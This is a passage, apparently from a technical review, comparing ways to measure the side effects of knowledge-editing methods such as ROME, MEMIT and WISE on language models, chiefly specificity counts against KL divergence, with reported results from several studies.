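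Picozzi's second experiment was a harder test for the Fisher method. He fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70M, and measured the divergence on 16 prompts not used in training. He compared the Fisher method with a carefully tuned version of ordinary training that also penalised KL divergence. Divergence was 1.57 times as large with the KL penalty as with the Fisher method, with an interval from 1.14 to 1.98. Separate tests of whether the model kept its abilities did not support a broader conclusion. FisherEdit's small gains on neighbouring facts also suggest that the advantage shrinks when the score measures something the method doesn't directly minimise.

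### Counts against divergences

The oldest of these comparisons measured the same edits with both a count and a divergence. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that after ROME moved the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre could make the model say that Obama was born in Rome. The edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". CounterFact misses the first problem because its prompts about neighbouring subjects don't mention the edited subject, and the second because it compares only the old and new objects.

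They therefore made two changes. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, states the edited fact before each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They also calculated the KL divergence between the original and edited models over all possible next tokens. Here are their results for GPT-2 XL, where the count is CounterFact's usual specificity score:

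| Method | Count, usual prompts | Count, CounterFact+ | Divergence, usual prompts (millionths) | Divergence, CounterFact+ (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROME | 76% | 14% | 1.5 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 0.29 | 9.0 |

The new prompts, which mentioned the edited subject, made the biggest difference. ROME's count fell from 76 to 14 percent on them, so even the old measure detected the damage. On the usual prompts, ROME and MEMIT had almost the same count, but ROME's divergence was five times as large. The divergence also separates the effect of the edit from that of the prompt, because an unedited model's divergence from itself is always zero. The count, by contrast, fell to 52 percent without any edit when the prompt first stated the edited fact.

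On CounterFact+, constrained fine-tuning changes the model least by the count, while MEMIT changes it least by the divergence, though only by a small margin. MEMIT raised the new object's probability above the old one's more often, but fine-tuning probably spread its changes over more of the other tokens.

The divergences in the table are too small to be in nats. On CounterFact+, ROME lowered the average difference in probability between the old and new objects by 0.46, which requires a divergence of at least 0.1 nats. The researchers probably divided each sum by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000. ROME's 33 millionths would then be about 1.7 nats. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, but the figures can't be compared directly with divergences from other papers.

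Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure more systematically by repeating their MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different strengths of the penalty that protects other facts, over a 10,000-fold range. As they weakened the penalty, the average divergence on unrelated CounterFact prompts rose from 0.015 to 0.552 nats, and the share of prompts with the same most probable token fell from 95 to 74 percent. The usual count fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent. A second count, which requires the exact reference answer, varied without a clear pattern.

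This is good evidence that the usual counts are insensitive, but weaker evidence that the divergence is the right measure, because they judged it against how much the edits disturbed the outputs of the edited layers, which is another continuous measure of change. Their proposal has still had some influence. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports divergences alongside the usual specificity scores.

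### What counts as damage

Some of these disagreements are empirical. More experiments could show how well the divergence on new text predicts forgetting under supervised training, and how large an edit can be before the Fisher approximation fails. The best test for editing would insert the same facts by several methods, calculate all the measures for each, and check them against questions that none of the methods used.

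Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. WISE changed the fewest answers on zsRE in the ranking by Liu and colleagues, but it came seventh of the ten methods by divergence. MEMIT changed slightly more answers, yet its average divergence was about a third of WISE's. WISE is therefore the better choice for keeping as many answers as possible the same, and MEMIT is better for keeping the probabilities close.

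The studies of forgetting also depend on a choice of this kind, because they judge every measure by how well it predicts a loss of accuracy on a chosen set of benchmarks. The choice of benchmark can determine whether a model appears to have forgotten anything. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on news documents, its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 47.4 to 53.9 percent, while its score on a test of professional knowledge fell from 34.7 to 26.9 percent.

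Accuracy also rises when an edit corrects a mistake, whereas specificity and KL divergence count the correction as a change like any other. If an edit about the Eiffel Tower also corrected the model's answer about the Louvre, a developer who wants a more accurate model would welcome it, but one who has already tested the old model and wants everything else to stay the same would have to test the edited one.
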